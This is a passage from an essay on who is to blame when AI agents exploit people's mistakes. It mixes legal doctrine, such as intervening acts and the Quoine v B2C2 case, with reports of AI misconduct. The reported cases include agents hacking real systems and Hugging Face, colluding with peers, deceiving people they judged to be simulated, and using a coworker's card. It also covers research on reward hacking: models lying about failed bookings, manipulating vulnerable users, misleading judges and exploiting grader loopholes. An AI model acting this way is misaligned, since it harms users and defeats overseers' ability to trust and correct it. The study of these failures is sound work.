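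The Indian Express also reports that whenever the model argued wrongly about whether its targets were real, it concluded that they were simulated. Honest confusion would probably produce some errors in the other direction too. The model may have believed what suited its task. Or it may have followed a habit, since Anthropic says that many of its training environments are simulations, and that its models may therefore lean towards assuming they are in one when unsure. Such a habit could make the belief sincere, but it would not explain why the model treated some people in a conversation as real and decided that the ones it was deceiving were not.

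### Hugging Face

The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July seem to have understood more clearly what they were doing. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), staff of METR and the safety organisation Redwood Research, concluded in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that the attack was mainly an attempt to learn how the agents' test was scored. They also concluded that the agents realised it was out of bounds and unethical but joined in to help a shared effort and their "peers". On that account, the agents could not be excused on the grounds that they mistook the facts or assumed they had permission.

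The three investigators had six days at OpenAI and far too much material to read, so they gave much of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part in the attack. Wijk and colleagues did not catch the model misleading them, but they say they cannot rule it out, which weakens the evidence.

### Whose goal it was

None of these investigators reports any sign of ill will. Anthropic found no goals in its models beyond the tasks it had given them, and AISI also attributed its agents' conduct to the challenge they were trying to solve. If malice requires ill will, then none of the agents was malicious. If knowingly using a mistake is enough, the Hugging Face agents come closest to malice, followed closely by Mythos 5. Opus 4.7 is a doubtful case because it knew whom it was attacking but perhaps not that it lacked permission.

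Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute thinks there is little motive to explain. "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks," she says in Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*. She shares Lewis and Cools's worry about the word "rogue". Her explanation works well for the first hours of most of these runs, when the models were doing what such an exercise requires, but less well for the invented reviewers, because nobody had told the agent to deceive anyone. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, stresses in the same article that agents repeatedly chose routes their operators had not authorised when those routes looked useful. The two views are compatible, since people supplied the goal and the agents decided how much to disregard in pursuing it.

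Staging more tests can't easily settle how much an agent would disregard. When Anthropic built a simulated version of the capture-the-flag incidents, Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82 per cent of 150 runs. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so in 31 and 33 per cent. But in every harmful run the model had said, correctly, that something about the situation was fake. In about a quarter of the harmful runs by Mythos 5, it accepted that the machines were real but maintained that the people were bots or actors. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators treat bad behaviour in such tests as important evidence even when the model says it is in a simulation. That seems sensible, given how poor the model's reasons for saying so have been.

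One of the smaller cases that Anthropic reports involved no hacking and closely resembles Dana's. During training, Mythos 5 had to buy a ticket. It saw no card meant for its own use, but it had access to a coworker's. It noted that using another person's card without clear authorisation might be financial misuse, then went ahead because it believed it was in a sandbox (a sealed test environment). It was right, and the coworker was imaginary, so the purchase harmed no one, but Mythos 5 has also mistaken real people for imaginary ones. Reckless or dishonest acts excused on this sort of ground turned up in about 0.025 per cent of its training episodes, some of them in tasks where a flaw had made the intended solution unavailable.

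## Whether the victim's carelessness lessens the wrong

The organisations that Anthropic's models broke into seem to have left basic weaknesses in their systems, much as Dana left her key where the whole office could find it. Saying that such people have themselves to blame could mean either that the assistant did Dana less of a wrong because she made it easy, or that Dana is partly responsible for losing her files. One can be true without the other. Someone who leaves his front door unlocked has been foolish, and his insurer may refuse to pay, but the burglar had no more right to the television than if he had picked the lock.

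A victim's carelessness can lessen the wrong indirectly, by changing what the other person has reason to believe. A chair left on the pavement, for example, looks like something anyone may take. An assistant that uses a key it knows is private does not have this excuse.

Dana did not accept the risk of losing the way a poker player does, because failing to think about a risk is different from agreeing to it. Treating wrongs against careless people as less serious would also give exploiters a reason to seek them out, and people who are tired, old or ill would get the least protection.

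So Dana's carelessness does not make knowingly using her key any more acceptable. Whether it makes her partly responsible for the loss is harder to settle.

### Breaking the chain

Dana would not have suffered the loss without her lapse, because the assistant could not have used a key it never found. But people are not responsible for everything that would not have happened without them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the Law* gives the example of a doctor who fails to prescribe an effective contraceptive. If the child conceived as a result grows up to murder someone, the doctor is not responsible for the death.

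The legal philosophers H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré proposed that if one person creates a situation, and another person's free, deliberate and informed act then causes harm, the later act normally relieves the first person of responsibility, unless the two were working together. *Novus Actus and Beyond* (2021), an article on causation in the English criminal courts, quotes their description of the second person as someone "who intends to exploit the situation created by the first". That description fits a human colleague who knowingly uses Dana's key very well.

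Suppose someone wrongfully blocks a footpath, and a walker has to take a more dangerous route beside a canal. If the walker slips and falls in, we blame whoever blocked the path. But if a passer-by deliberately throws him in, we blame the passer-by, even though the walker would not have been there if the path had been clear.

Honoré defended the principle partly by considering success. If everyone who made an outcome possible were responsible for it, a student who passed an examination would have to share the credit equally with her parents, teacher, doctor and whoever paid her grant. Limiting responsibility lets people regard some outcomes as their own doing.

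The courts have not applied the principle consistently. In *Kennedy (No 2)*, Lord Bingham relied on it to hold that a man who supplied a drug had not caused an addict to inject it. *Novus Actus and Beyond* objects that an addict craving his next dose is a strange example of free choice. A gunman who uses a hostage as a shield remains responsible for the death if a police officer negligently shoots the hostage, even though the officer acted freely enough for the victim's family to win damages.

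### When the later act is a machine's

If Dana's assistant counts as a free, deliberate and informed agent, blame shifts towards it when it knowingly uses her key, and her lapse is just part of the circumstances, like the walker's detour. If the assistant doesn't count as such an agent, its use of the key is more like a fire spreading or a dog getting out, and blame falls on whichever person was careless.

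That human being need not be Dana. Her colleague gave the assistant the job, her employer gave it access to the shared folders, and its developer trained it. When a burglar uses a crowbar, nobody blames the householder more because the crowbar lacks free will. Similarly, a company that calls its product a mere tool hasn't shown that its customers are at fault, and it has given people a good reason to look more closely at the company.

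The assistant cannot be held legally responsible, because according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, only human beings and bodies such as companies and states can bear legal responsibility. If a court held that the assistant's choice relieved everyone who acted before it of responsibility, Dana would have nobody to sue. A developer might welcome that result, which is the legal version of Cools's worry about the word "rogue".

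Hart and Honoré's principle does not require it, because an act can be free in relation to one person and not in relation to another. Glanville Williams, a criminal lawyer who adopted the principle, said that a later actor does not take over responsibility if he acts under pressure "resulting from the defendant's conduct". Dana put no pressure on the assistant. Its developer trained it to finish tasks, and her colleague told it to finish this one. Training is not quite pressure, but it shaped the assistant's choice far more than anything Dana did. So we can say that the assistant's choice relieves Dana of blame and still hold the developer responsible.

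Joel Feinberg held that the more expectable a later act is, the less it separates the earlier conduct from the harm, whether or not the act is voluntary. This test can be applied to machines without deciding whether they are free. A developer that has seen its agents use stray passwords in testing has good reason to expect that one of them will use Dana's.

Feinberg's test is less attractive when the person who acted first is also the victim. As more assistants use keys they find lying around, leaving one out becomes more foolish, so under the test Dana's share of responsibility would grow because other people's machines were behaving worse. That would be a good reason to warn her, but not to reduce what the developer owes her.

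Feinberg also gave weight to whether the earlier person intended to trigger the later act, which matters when an exploiter induces the carelessness. *Novus Actus and Beyond* discusses the case of Field, who knew he was in another man's will. Field pretended to love the man, secretly drugged him for months to make him think he was losing his mind, and then encouraged him to drink large amounts of whisky, hoping it would kill him. The whisky and a sedative together did kill him. Field argued on appeal that the man had chosen to drink, but the court upheld his conviction because the man had not known why Field was offering him whisky. *Novus Actus and Beyond* finds this reasoning strained, since the man knew what he was drinking, but accepts the result because Field had worked so long to bring him to that state. Saying that Dana should have been paying attention would be an equally poor excuse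 for an assistant that sends her trivial questions.

### Those whose duty was to prevent it

A person with a duty to guard against a deliberate act is not relieved of responsibility because someone else committed it. The leading English authority is the House of Lords' decision in *Home Office v Dorset Yacht Co Ltd* (1970). In September 1962, three officers were in charge of a party of borstal trainees (young offenders in custody) on an island in Poole Harbour. The officers had orders to keep the trainees under control but, on the facts the court had to assume, they went to bed. Seven trainees took a yacht, ran it into another moored nearby, then boarded the second yacht and damaged it further. Its owners sued the Home Office, which was answerable for the officers.

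The Home Office argued that nobody is liable for a wrong committed by another adult who is not acting on his behalf. Lord Reid replied that the claim concerned the officers' own carelessness. He said a later human act can break the chain of causation, but not if it was "something very likely to happen" as a result of the carelessness. Foreseeability is not enough, since a lottery win is foreseeable but is not the probable result of buying a ticket. On the assumed facts, all the escaped trainees had criminal records, five had escaped from borstals before, and the harbour was full of boats. If the theft of a boat was likely, it made no difference that it was a crime.

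Lord Reid's test has protected some careless defendants. In *Lamb v Camden LBC* (1981), which reached the Court of Appeal of England and Wales, a householder sought nearly £30,000 from the local council for thefts and malicious damage by squatters. The official referee who first heard the claim cited Lord Reid and decided that this damage was too remote from what the council had done.

A company that tests an agent's ability to hack is in much the same position as the borstal officers, because keeping the agent contained is part of its job. When misconfigured tests let models reach real systems in 2026, the fact that the models had chosen to break in would have been a weak defence for the companies running the tests.

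The exception can also apply to Dana. If the account held only her own files, she failed to protect only herself. But if it held her clients' medical records, and her job included keeping them private, the clients could say that she had a duty to prevent exactly this sort of intrusion, and that the assistant's knowing use of the key did not relieve her of it. She would then share responsibility for their loss, though the assistant would have wronged them just as much as if she had hidden the key well.

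### Contributory negligence

A court can also find that both sides caused the harm and divide the loss between them. Under the doctrine of contributory negligence, someone injured by a negligent driver recovers less, or nothing, if their own negligence contributed to the injury.

Common-law courts have traditionally not reduced damages for a victim's carelessness when the wrong was intentional. A pickpocket owes the full amount even if the wallet was sticking out of its owner's pocket, and a swindler can't reduce what he owes by arguing that his victim should have read the contract more carefully. This seems right. It makes sense to compare the faults of a careless driver and a careless pedestrian, because both failed to look where they were going. But if the pickpocket owed only three-quarters of what was in the wallet, he would keep the other quarter and so profit from choosing a careless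 victim.

The difference could cost Dana money. Suppose her files are worth £1,000 and a court thinks she was a quarter to blame for losing them. If a human colleague had destroyed them on purpose, he would presumably owe her the full £1,000. If an AI assistant did the same and the court could hold only its developer liable, and only for negligence, she might get £750. She would lose £250 because the agent that deliberately destroyed her files was not a person. Ayres and Balkin's objective standard for AI might close this gap, because courts would presume that a program intends the foreseeable consequences of what it does.

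### Accepting an offer that one knows is a mistake

Both sides of a bargain may try to do well out of it, so the law lets a party knowingly use some of the other side's errors, but not all. In *Hartog v Colin and Shields*, an English case of 1939, sellers of hare skins quoted a price per pound when they had meant a price per piece, which made the skins much too cheap. The buyer accepted, and sued when the sellers would not deliver. The buyer lost, even though the mistake was entirely the sellers', because the judge concluded from the earlier negotiations and the custom of the trade that the buyer "could not reasonably have supposed" that the offer expressed the sellers' real intention.

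The Singapore Court of Appeal explained the reasoning behind such cases in *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020), which concerned trades between computer programs. The law normally holds people to what they appear to have agreed, since no one could rely on a contract if the other side could escape it by claiming to have been confused. But a person who knows that the other side is mistaken about a term, such as the price, cannot claim that both sides agreed on it.

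A mistake about anything else usually leaves the contract binding, even if the other side knew about it. In *Smith v Hughes* (1871), a racehorse trainer bought new oats thinking they were old. The judges held that he could not escape the contract merely because the farmer had let him keep thinking so. In a more recent English case, a negotiator settled a shipping claim while mistaken about the date a ship had finished unloading. The other side's employee noticed and kept quiet, but the settlement was still binding.

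This distinction fits two earlier examples fairly well. The shopkeeper who left a digit off the camera's label was mistaken about the price, so a buyer who realises this cannot hold him to it. The stallholder who put a first edition in a box of cheap paperbacks meant to charge that price and was mistaken only about what he was selling. The distinction is less clear morally, because the employee who kept quiet about the date exploited a mistake as knowingly as the buyer of the hare skins did.

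Singapore law offers two ways to escape a contract because of one side's mistake. At common law, the contract is void if the other party actually knew of a mistake about a fundamental term. Deliberately ignoring the obvious counts as knowledge, much as awareness of a high probability does in the Model Penal Code. In equity (a body of rules that judges developed to soften the common law), a court can grant relief even if the other party only ought to have known of the mistake, provided he also behaved unconscionably. The Singapore Court of Appeal says that a judge applying the equitable rule should consider the mistaken party's carelessness, but that carelessness alone does not rule out relief.

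### Ten bitcoins for one ether

Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange in Singapore. It also placed about 98 per cent of the market-making orders, the standing offers to buy and sell that keep a market going. On 13 April 2017 Quoine changed some passwords and, through an oversight, failed to update the program that placed these orders. The program could no longer read prices from other exchanges, so it stopped making new offers, and the existing ones ran out over six days.

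Two traders had borrowed ether, one of the currencies, from Quoine. Because of the shortage of offers, Quoine's system classified them as possibly unable to repay and automatically bought ether for them at the best price available, which came from a program belonging to B2C2, a trading firm. The program normally calculated its prices from other offers on the exchange. When there were too few, it used a price its designer had typed in beforehand, which was 10 bitcoins for one ether when the going rate was about 0.04.

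In 13 trades, B2C2 received roughly 3,092 bitcoins for 309 ether, about 250 times the market rate. Quoine noticed the next day and reversed the trades, although completed orders were irreversible under its own terms. B2C2 sued for breach of contract, and Quoine argued that the trades were invalid because B2C2 had exploited a mistake by the two traders.

This was not quite a case of a careless victim, because the carelessness was Quoine's. The traders' mistake was to believe that the exchange would work, which was a reasonable assumption.

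### The programmer's knowledge

Four of the five judges sided with B2C2 on the contract, holding that the traders had made no mistake about a term. Both programs had worked as designed, and so produced the price. The traders had wrongly assumed that the exchange would not fail, but that assumption, like the trainer's belief about his oats, did not affect the terms. This would have been enough to defeat the common-law argument, but the majority also considered whether B2C2 would have had the necessary knowledge if the mistake had been about a term.

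No one at B2C2 knew about the trades when they happened. B2C2's program was deterministic, meaning that it always produced the same output from the same input and could not develop its own responses. The majority therefore considered the knowledge of the person who had decided those responses, Maxime Boonen, a director of B2C2 who had written nearly all of the program. The trial judge had compared such machines to a kitchen blender. To learn what someone intended by running a blender, one asks the person who filled it and switched it on, but a trading program does what its programmer arranged long before.

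The trial judge considered what Boonen knew when he wrote the program. The appeal judges extended the relevant period up to the moment of each contract, as WongPartnership's *Singapore Court of Appeal Clarifies Application of Unilateral Mistake in Algorithmic Trading* also notes. Without this change, a programmer who learned of a mistake later could leave his program running to profit from it, then plead that he had known nothing when he wrote it.

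The majority asked whether Boonen, even without foreseeing this particular breakdown, had known or ought to have known that only someone making a mistake would ever accept his fallback price, and whether he had acted to take advantage of that. They accepted the trial judge's finding that he had not. He had put in the price mainly to keep the program running and to protect B2C2 if something unexpected happened. He had also lowered it twice, from a very high number to 50 bitcoins and then to 10. The trial judge called this opportunistic but not "sinister".

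The morning after the trades, Boonen sent Quoine an email headed "Major Quoine database breakdown". Quoine took this as proof that he knew there had been a mistake. The majority said the email showed only what he knew afterwards, and that he would not have been so surprised if he had set a trap.

### Lord Mance's dissent

Jonathan Mance, a former judge of the UK Supreme Court, would have let Quoine reverse the trades. He agreed that the traders had made no mistake about a contract term, but thought equity could help if a mistake was fundamental enough. He thought the majority's test was almost impossible for Quoine to meet, because Boonen would have had to know in advance either that this breakdown was coming or that every trade at his price would be a mistake. He also objected that the majority had ignored what a human trader who saw such an absurd price would know about the rest of the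 market, only because computers had made the trades.

Mance would have asked what any reasonable trader would have thought if he had known the circumstances. Such a trader would obviously have recognised a mistake, since B2C2 was connected to 15 exchanges and Boonen's email showed that he had recognised it himself. "Computers are outworkers, not overlords", Mance wrote, and people who use them do not agree to be bound by whatever an obvious malfunction produces. He thought that keeping a windfall after recognising it as a mistake could be as unconscionable as helping to cause the mistake.

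He also said that Quoine's carelessness did not automatically defeat its claim, because mistakes usually involve some fault. The court has to weigh that fault against the size of the loss and what the other side knew. Here a series of avoidable errors might cost someone millions of dollars and give B2C2 a profit it had never bargained for. He added that a mouse could have chewed through Quoine's cable with the same result, and the law would then need an answer that did not depend on anybody's fault.

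Pogge's distinction between passively profiting from a mistake and actively taking advantage of it helps to separate the two judgments. B2C2 profited passively while the trades were going through, but began to take advantage when it insisted on keeping the bitcoins once it knew about the mistake. The majority considered only the first stage, because that was when the contracts were formed, while Mance considered both.

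Mance's position seems morally stronger. The majority's best reply is that traders need to know their contracts will stand. Traders who use fast programs agree to deal without checking the final terms, and the gains may reach other people before anyone notices a mistake. B2C2's program had already sold nearly a third of the bitcoins on other exchanges, although nobody argued that this prevented Quoine from reversing the trades. Mance would have protected innocent buyers in such a case, but under his approach nobody could be sure of a contract until a judge had decided whether the price was absurd or merely surprising.

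### Programs that learn

The majority's test works for B2C2's program because a person chose the number 10. Nobody makes a choice like that for an agent built on a language model. Its developer trains it on many tasks and does not know which offers it will accept, and it may respond differently to the same offer on different days. The trial judge in *Quoine* expected the law to develop further, particularly for a computer that could be said to have "a mind of its own".

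Suppose a shopping agent finds the camera with a digit missing from its price, writes in its reasoning that the price is almost certainly an error, and buys the camera. A human buyer who thought the same would lose the camera under *Hartog*. But neither the agent's developer nor its user knows of the mistake, so if only their knowledge counts, the sale stands. Anyone who wanted to profit from other people's mistakes would then do better to use an agent than to buy things themselves. Kelvin Low and Eliza Mik, two critics of the trial judgment, had warned that automated contracting might make its users immune from the law of mistake in this way.

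The majority's test is somewhat flexible. It counts knowledge of a type of mistake, so it might apply to a developer that knew its agents bought mispriced goods. It also covers whoever is running the program, so it might apply to a user who read the agent's reasoning and let it continue. But both would have to be acting to take advantage of the mistake, and a developer could truthfully say that it trained the agent to find bargains and never designed it to exploit errors.

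A court could instead treat the person the agent was buying for as knowing what the agent registered. This is the most direct solution, and the agent's written reasoning would often be good evidence of what it registered. But the court would have to accept that a program can know something in the relevant sense, and developers might respond by building agents that write down less.

Mance's test does not depend on what the agent knew. The shop would get its camera back because any reasonable buyer would have seen that the price was wrong. The test is weaker where a machine notices what a person would miss. An agent might compare ten thousand price lists, work out that one wholesaler has misplaced a decimal point in a bulk discount, and buy for that reason. A reasonable human buyer might have seen nothing odd, so the test could let the sale stand. In 2020 the majority thought that Parliament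 might eventually have to redesign the rules for algorithmic trading, but saw no need yet.

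## Why search and training make mistakes more dangerous than chance does

A shopper who buys a few things a week will hardly ever see a price with a misplaced decimal point, but an agent that compares ten thousand price lists probably will. The wholesaler who made the mistake was equally careless in both cases, and neither buyer wishes him harm, but he loses far more money when something is looking for such mistakes.

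### Trying every door

Suppose that one door in 100 is unlocked. Someone who tries a single door at random gets in 1 per cent of the time. Someone who tries 100 doors stays out only if every one of them is locked. If the doors are independent of each other, the chance of that is 0.99 to the power of 100, or about 0.37, so he gets in about 63 per cent of the time:

1 − 0.99<sup>100</sup> ≈ 0.63

His chances are about even after 69 doors and about 95 per cent after 300.

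A man trying doors is equally likely to get in whether he is a burglar or wants shelter from the rain. People who disagree about whether an aim without ill will is malicious can still agree that an aim makes rare mistakes matter, because someone with an aim keeps trying until something works.

A colleague looking for the holiday rota opens two or three folders and will probably never see Dana's key. An AI assistant that needs access to her account can read the whole shared drive in a few minutes, and copies of it may be doing the same in a thousand other offices.

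Correcting mistakes one at a time also works much better against chance than against search. Suppose a building has 200 doors and the caretaker has forgotten to lock two of them. A visitor who leans on a door at random falls through it 1 per cent of the time, and locking one of the two doors halves that risk. Someone who tries the doors one by one until one opens still gets in, but now has to try about 100 doors on average instead of 67.

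### Safety and security

Engineers treat safety and security as different problems. Safety deals with faults that arise by chance, such as a worn part or a tired operator, while security deals with opponents who look for faults and change their methods when one stops working.

A safety engineer can estimate how often a part fails and add a backup. If each of two brakes fails on one journey in a thousand, and they fail independently, both will fail together on one journey in a million. That estimate no longer applies if someone cuts both cables. Dana's employer might likewise ask a second person to check the shared folders for stray keys. The two of them are unlikely to be careless in the same week by chance, but an assistant that sends trivial questions to both can make their lapses coincide. A backup that works well against found mistakes may therefore fail against induced ones.

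In *The Coming AI Hackers* (Belfer Center, 2021), Schneier distinguishes bugs from vulnerabilities. A bug is any mistake in a program, and ordinary users seldom run into most of them. A vulnerability is a bug that an attacker can trigger deliberately for gain. He finds both in tax law. A typo in a 2017 American law classified death benefits for military families as earned income, and some families received surprise bills of $10,000 or more. That was only a bug, because nobody could use it to pay less tax. The interaction between Irish and Dutch tax rules was a vulnerability, which large technology companies used to move their profits to places with little or no tax.

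A searcher can also use one mistake to reach the next. In 2017, Chinese military hackers got into Equifax, a credit agency, through a flaw in a complaints website, found usernames and passwords inside, and used those to go further. Over four months they took personal information about 147 million people.

### Machines that look for loopholes

Schneier expects AI systems to exploit human mistakes because they try more kinds of solution than people do and don't share our sense of what is out of the question. He describes a robot vacuum cleaner that was supposed to learn not to bump into things. It learned to drive backwards, because it had no sensors at the back to register the bumps. In a football simulation, a program discovered that if it kicked the ball out of play, the goalkeeper had to throw it in, leaving the goal undefended. Programmers can rule out any trick they have seen, but Schneier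 thinks there will always be others they did not anticipate.

His report says that flexible social norms leave more loopholes than rigid rules do, but his essay describes vagueness as a short-term defence, because a machine could search only where people had put the rules, the goal and the feedback into a form it could compute. Both claims were plausible in 2021. Language models can now work from vague instructions, so vagueness has lost much of its value as a defence but still leaves loopholes.

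Schneier also expects search to favour defenders in the long run, since they can find and fix flaws before anyone else finds them. This is a good reason for optimism about software, but it is less reassuring about Dana, because being busy can't be patched like a software flaw.

### Training on approval

Language models go through a different kind of search before anyone uses them. In reinforcement learning, a model produces many answers, something scores them, and training makes the kinds of answer that scored well more likely, whatever the reason for the score. If the scores come from people, or from a program that imitates people, an answer may score well because it is good or because someone misjudged it. Training tries so many answers that it is likely to find some that score well by mistake, and it then makes those kinds of answer more likely too.

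Two experiments from 2024 tested this. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that had already had safety training. Other language models played its users and rated its replies thumbs up or thumbs down. After each batch of conversations, the researchers retrained the model on the ratings and began again.

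In one of their four settings, a user asked the model to book a ticket, but the booking tool returned an error that the user could not see. Users tended to give the model poor ratings when it mentioned the error, so it learned to say that the booking had succeeded, or to ask whether the trip was really a good idea.

In another setting, users talked about their problems as they might with a therapist, and some wanted encouragement to do something harmful, such as taking drugs. Williams and colleagues made most users independent-minded and a few gullible or too reliant on the chatbot. Only those few rewarded harmful encouragement. Even when they made up just 2 per cent of users, the model learned to encourage them while giving everyone else sensible advice. Encouraging everyone would have lost the approval of the other 98 per cent, so a model scored best by telling the two groups apart.

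Behaviour like this is hard to detect. An inspector who reads 20 conversations at random has about a 67 per cent chance of seeing none with the vulnerable 2 per cent. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language also showed no difference between this model and the original.

Williams and colleagues then used another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data. In the booking setting, this stopped the lies about successful bookings, but the trained model learned to steer users away from booking instead, which is harder to notice.

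The model's written reasoning almost always justified the harmful advice as for the user's own good, though in rare cases it included an explicit harmful motive. The usual justification doesn't look like ill will, but written reasoning may not reflect how a model reached its answer. The experiment's main weakness is that no real people took part. Similar behaviour also appeared in Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters, which are still small by current standards.

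### Wrong answers that convince people

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, did use real people as judges. RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback. They trained one small model to answer questions about long stories and another to write computer programs. During training, the rewards came from automatic substitutes for human approval. For the stories, the substitutes were models trained on people's ratings, either of similar answers or of chatbots in general. For the programs, the reward depended on passing the two easiest tests available.

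Wen and colleagues then gave 35 experienced readers three minutes to judge each story answer, and 10 engineering and computing students ten minutes to judge each program. The judges earned more for being right and did not know whether an answer came from before or after training. Training barely improved the answers' accuracy, but the judges approved them more often, including many more of the wrong ones.

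| Task and source of reward | Rise in approval (percentage points) | Wrong answers accepted before training | Wrong answers accepted after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, ratings of similar answers | 6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Stories, ratings of chatbots in general | 9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, two easiest tests | 14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The trained story model invented more plausible evidence, including statistics. The trained programming model wrote tangled code that was hard for people to read but passed the simple tests they made up. The students spent slightly longer on the programs written after training, so they had not become lazier.

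These results now look much weaker as evidence about ordinary training. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, found that the code cut the stories so short that, in 86 to 88 per cent of cases, the remaining text did not contain enough information to answer the question. The reward models were not given the story at all, so they could reward answers only for sounding right, not for being accurate. Wen's team replied that this lack of information was part of the design, but their paper does not mention it.

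Chandna and colleagues corrected these problems in one of the three set-ups, and also used a newer model and let it reason before answering. Accuracy then rose from 49 to 72 per cent during training. When they restored the cuts but kept their other changes, the model learned little, but its accuracy did not fall as its reward rose, so the cuts can't be the whole explanation. They did not repeat the study with human judges. Nor do they dispute that training on approval creates an incentive to mislead, which they say has already shown up in commercial systems trained on users' feedback. (Carroll also co-led the experiment with simulated users.)

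Wen's experiment suggests that a model will learn to be persuasive if it cannot find the right answer and its judge cannot check the answer it gives. The experiment does not show that ordinary training teaches models to mislead people.

### Which mistake gets found first

Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, proposed a formula for this kind of search. They trained a small model on maths problems and used other language models to grade it. Such graders have odd blind spots, and some will accept a lone "{" or the words "Thought process:" as a correct answer. For each bad answer of this sort, Lyu and colleagues calculated

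exposure = *N* × *p* × *f*

where *N* is the number of answers in each round of training, *p* is how often the model gives that bad answer before training starts, and *f* is how often the grader wrongly accepts it. Exposure is thus the number of undeserved rewards to expect per round. With 256 answers a round, a bad answer that the model gives 2 per cent of the time and the grader accepts half the time earns about 2.6 rewards. One that the grader accepts 90 per cent of the time, but that the model gives only once in a thousand answers, earns about 0.2. Training should therefore find the first flaw sooner, although the second is more glaring.

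The model came to exploit a flaw in 12 of the 36 main runs, and in all 12 it first exploited the flaw with the highest exposure. It first exploited the grader's most frequent error in only six. Lyu and colleagues also repeated four runs with a rule blocking one bad answer, as a developer might do after noticing it. Each time the model exploited another flaw instead, and exposure had correctly predicted which one in three of the four runs. *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue* (2026) describes a similar case, in which filters stopped some of a model's tricks but a new reward based on length led to others.

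In Lyu's main runs, exploitation occurred only on problems the model could rarely solve. The training method compares each answer with seven other attempts at the same problem. If only one of the eight is rewarded, it gets a boost of about 2.5 on the method's scale, but if six are rewarded, each gets only about 0.5. An undeserved reward therefore has the most influence where honest success is rare. The shortened stories in Wen's experiment made honest success rare, as did some of the faulty training tasks in which Mythos 5 acted recklessly.

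An important limit is that Lyu and colleagues had to plant the bad answers in the model beforehand. Without this step, the model gave a bad answer in only 19 of 174,760 attempts and never learned to exploit any of them in 300 rounds. This kind of search can't exploit a flaw that the model never finds by chance. Another limit is that the graders were programs, and people may have different blind spots.

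### Current models

The evidence about current commercial models is mostly indirect, but companies do use the kind of feedback that caused trouble in the simulations. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan et al., 2026) describes how Meta refined the models behind its chat characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger over 15 generations to make them more engaging. Ratings by trained annotators provided the main reward, but Meta also selected training data partly by predicting whether a user would give a thumbs up or continue the conversation within ten minutes. Neither signal distinguishes a user who is enjoying the conversation from one who finds it hard to leave.

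The difference matters because manipulation can keep people talking. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025), a preregistered experiment compared five manipulative replies to a user's goodbye with an ordinary one. All five made people stay longer and write more, in several cases partly because the reply angered them. The experiment did not involve training a model, but it shows which replies training for engagement would reinforce if a model ever tried them.

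*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) studies people in Britain, India and the United States, and separately measures how often a model tries manipulative tactics and how well those tactics work. These measurements roughly correspond to *p* and *f*, so they could help predict which human weaknesses a model would learn to exploit in training.

Recent models also still respond to incentives in their instructions. *SWE-DeceptionBench* (2026) tested seven models on software work and found that GPT-5.5's rate of active deception rose from 2.5 to 55 per cent under pressure, but offering GLM-5.2 a reward lowered its rate from 62.5 to about 49 per cent. These figures don't measure how training on approval shaped either model. It seems that the incentive is real and that nobody has established how strongly it affects the best current systems.

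### Exploitation that nobody planned

Suppose Dana's assistant distracts people purely out of habit, because in training it finished more jobs when they were busy, and its developer never thought of this. It would be wrong to call the habit designed, because nobody chose it. "Accident" is also a poor description, because accidents do not usually recur when one starts over, and a new assistant trained the same way might well pick up the same habit.

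A shop can end up in the same position if its owner pays by commission and dismisses whoever sells least. After ten years, most of the remaining staff sell expensive warranties to confused pensioners. The owner never asked for this, and each salesman may believe the warranties are good value. But the practice has survived because it works on confused people.

This is best treated as a third category, which could be called selected exploitation. The behaviour exists because of the victims' mistakes, as it would if someone had planned it, but no plan is needed. Not every unplanned effect of training belongs here. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) reports that a campaign for a good cause made an online platform more engaging, because the recommendation algorithm learned from users' reactions to the campaign. The algorithm may simply have got better at finding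 things people like. This would be exploitation only if the extra engagement depended on users' errors.

Exploitation that arises through selection is not malicious on the ill-will view, but on the knowing-use view it may be, depending on what the model registers about the people it affects. The model that gave harmful encouragement to only 2 per cent of its users must have responded to some sign of who they were, which a habit of flattering everyone would not require, but it may not have represented their trust as a mistake.

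### Once developers know

The developer chose the reward, whatever we decide about the model. A developer who had no reason to expect the result might be innocent or, at worst, negligent, but that excuse has become hard to make. *LLM Hypnosis* (2025) notes that companies repeatedly retrain models on new batches of user feedback, and cites OpenAI's 2025 disclosure that this can make a model sycophantic. *Engagement-Optimized Care* (2026), which concerns people who use chatbots for mental health support, accepts that flattery may emerge from training without anyone designing it, but calls such features "foreseeable".

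*Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation* (2026) describes a chatbot trained on a mixture of signals from users' behaviour, and warns that a company could use the same method to pursue only engagement. The chatbot's developers checked whether it was exploiting the reward before they released it, and would have stopped the experiment if users' distress had risen. They knew of the risk but did not disregard it, so they were not reckless in the Model Penal Code's sense. A developer who knew of the same risk and released a similar system without checking probably would be.

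A developer can foresee harm without knowing who the victims will be. If 2 per cent of a product's million users are easy to exploit, that is 20,000 people. A developer whose own tests show that its model misleads such users can be practically certain that some of them will be harmed. If it then keeps the model because those users raise its engagement figures, it has made their errors part of its business plan. The developer's state of mind can thus go from negligence to something close to purpose without any change in the model's behaviour.

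The Model Penal Code's rule about awareness of a high probability would apply here too, so a company that notices its ratings rising fastest among its most dependent users can't protect itself by choosing not to find out why. If methods like Lyu's turn out to work on people as well as on automatic graders, even a developer that has noticed nothing will have less excuse, because it could have predicted the most likely form of exploitation before training.

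## How people judge intended and unintended harm from humans and machines

Arguments about intention often appeal to what most people would say about a case, such as Alfred and his poison or a colleague who uses Dana's key. Psychologists have tested what people say by giving them versions of a short story that differ in one detail, such as what the agent wanted, to see how much their answers change.

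### Belief, desire and outcome

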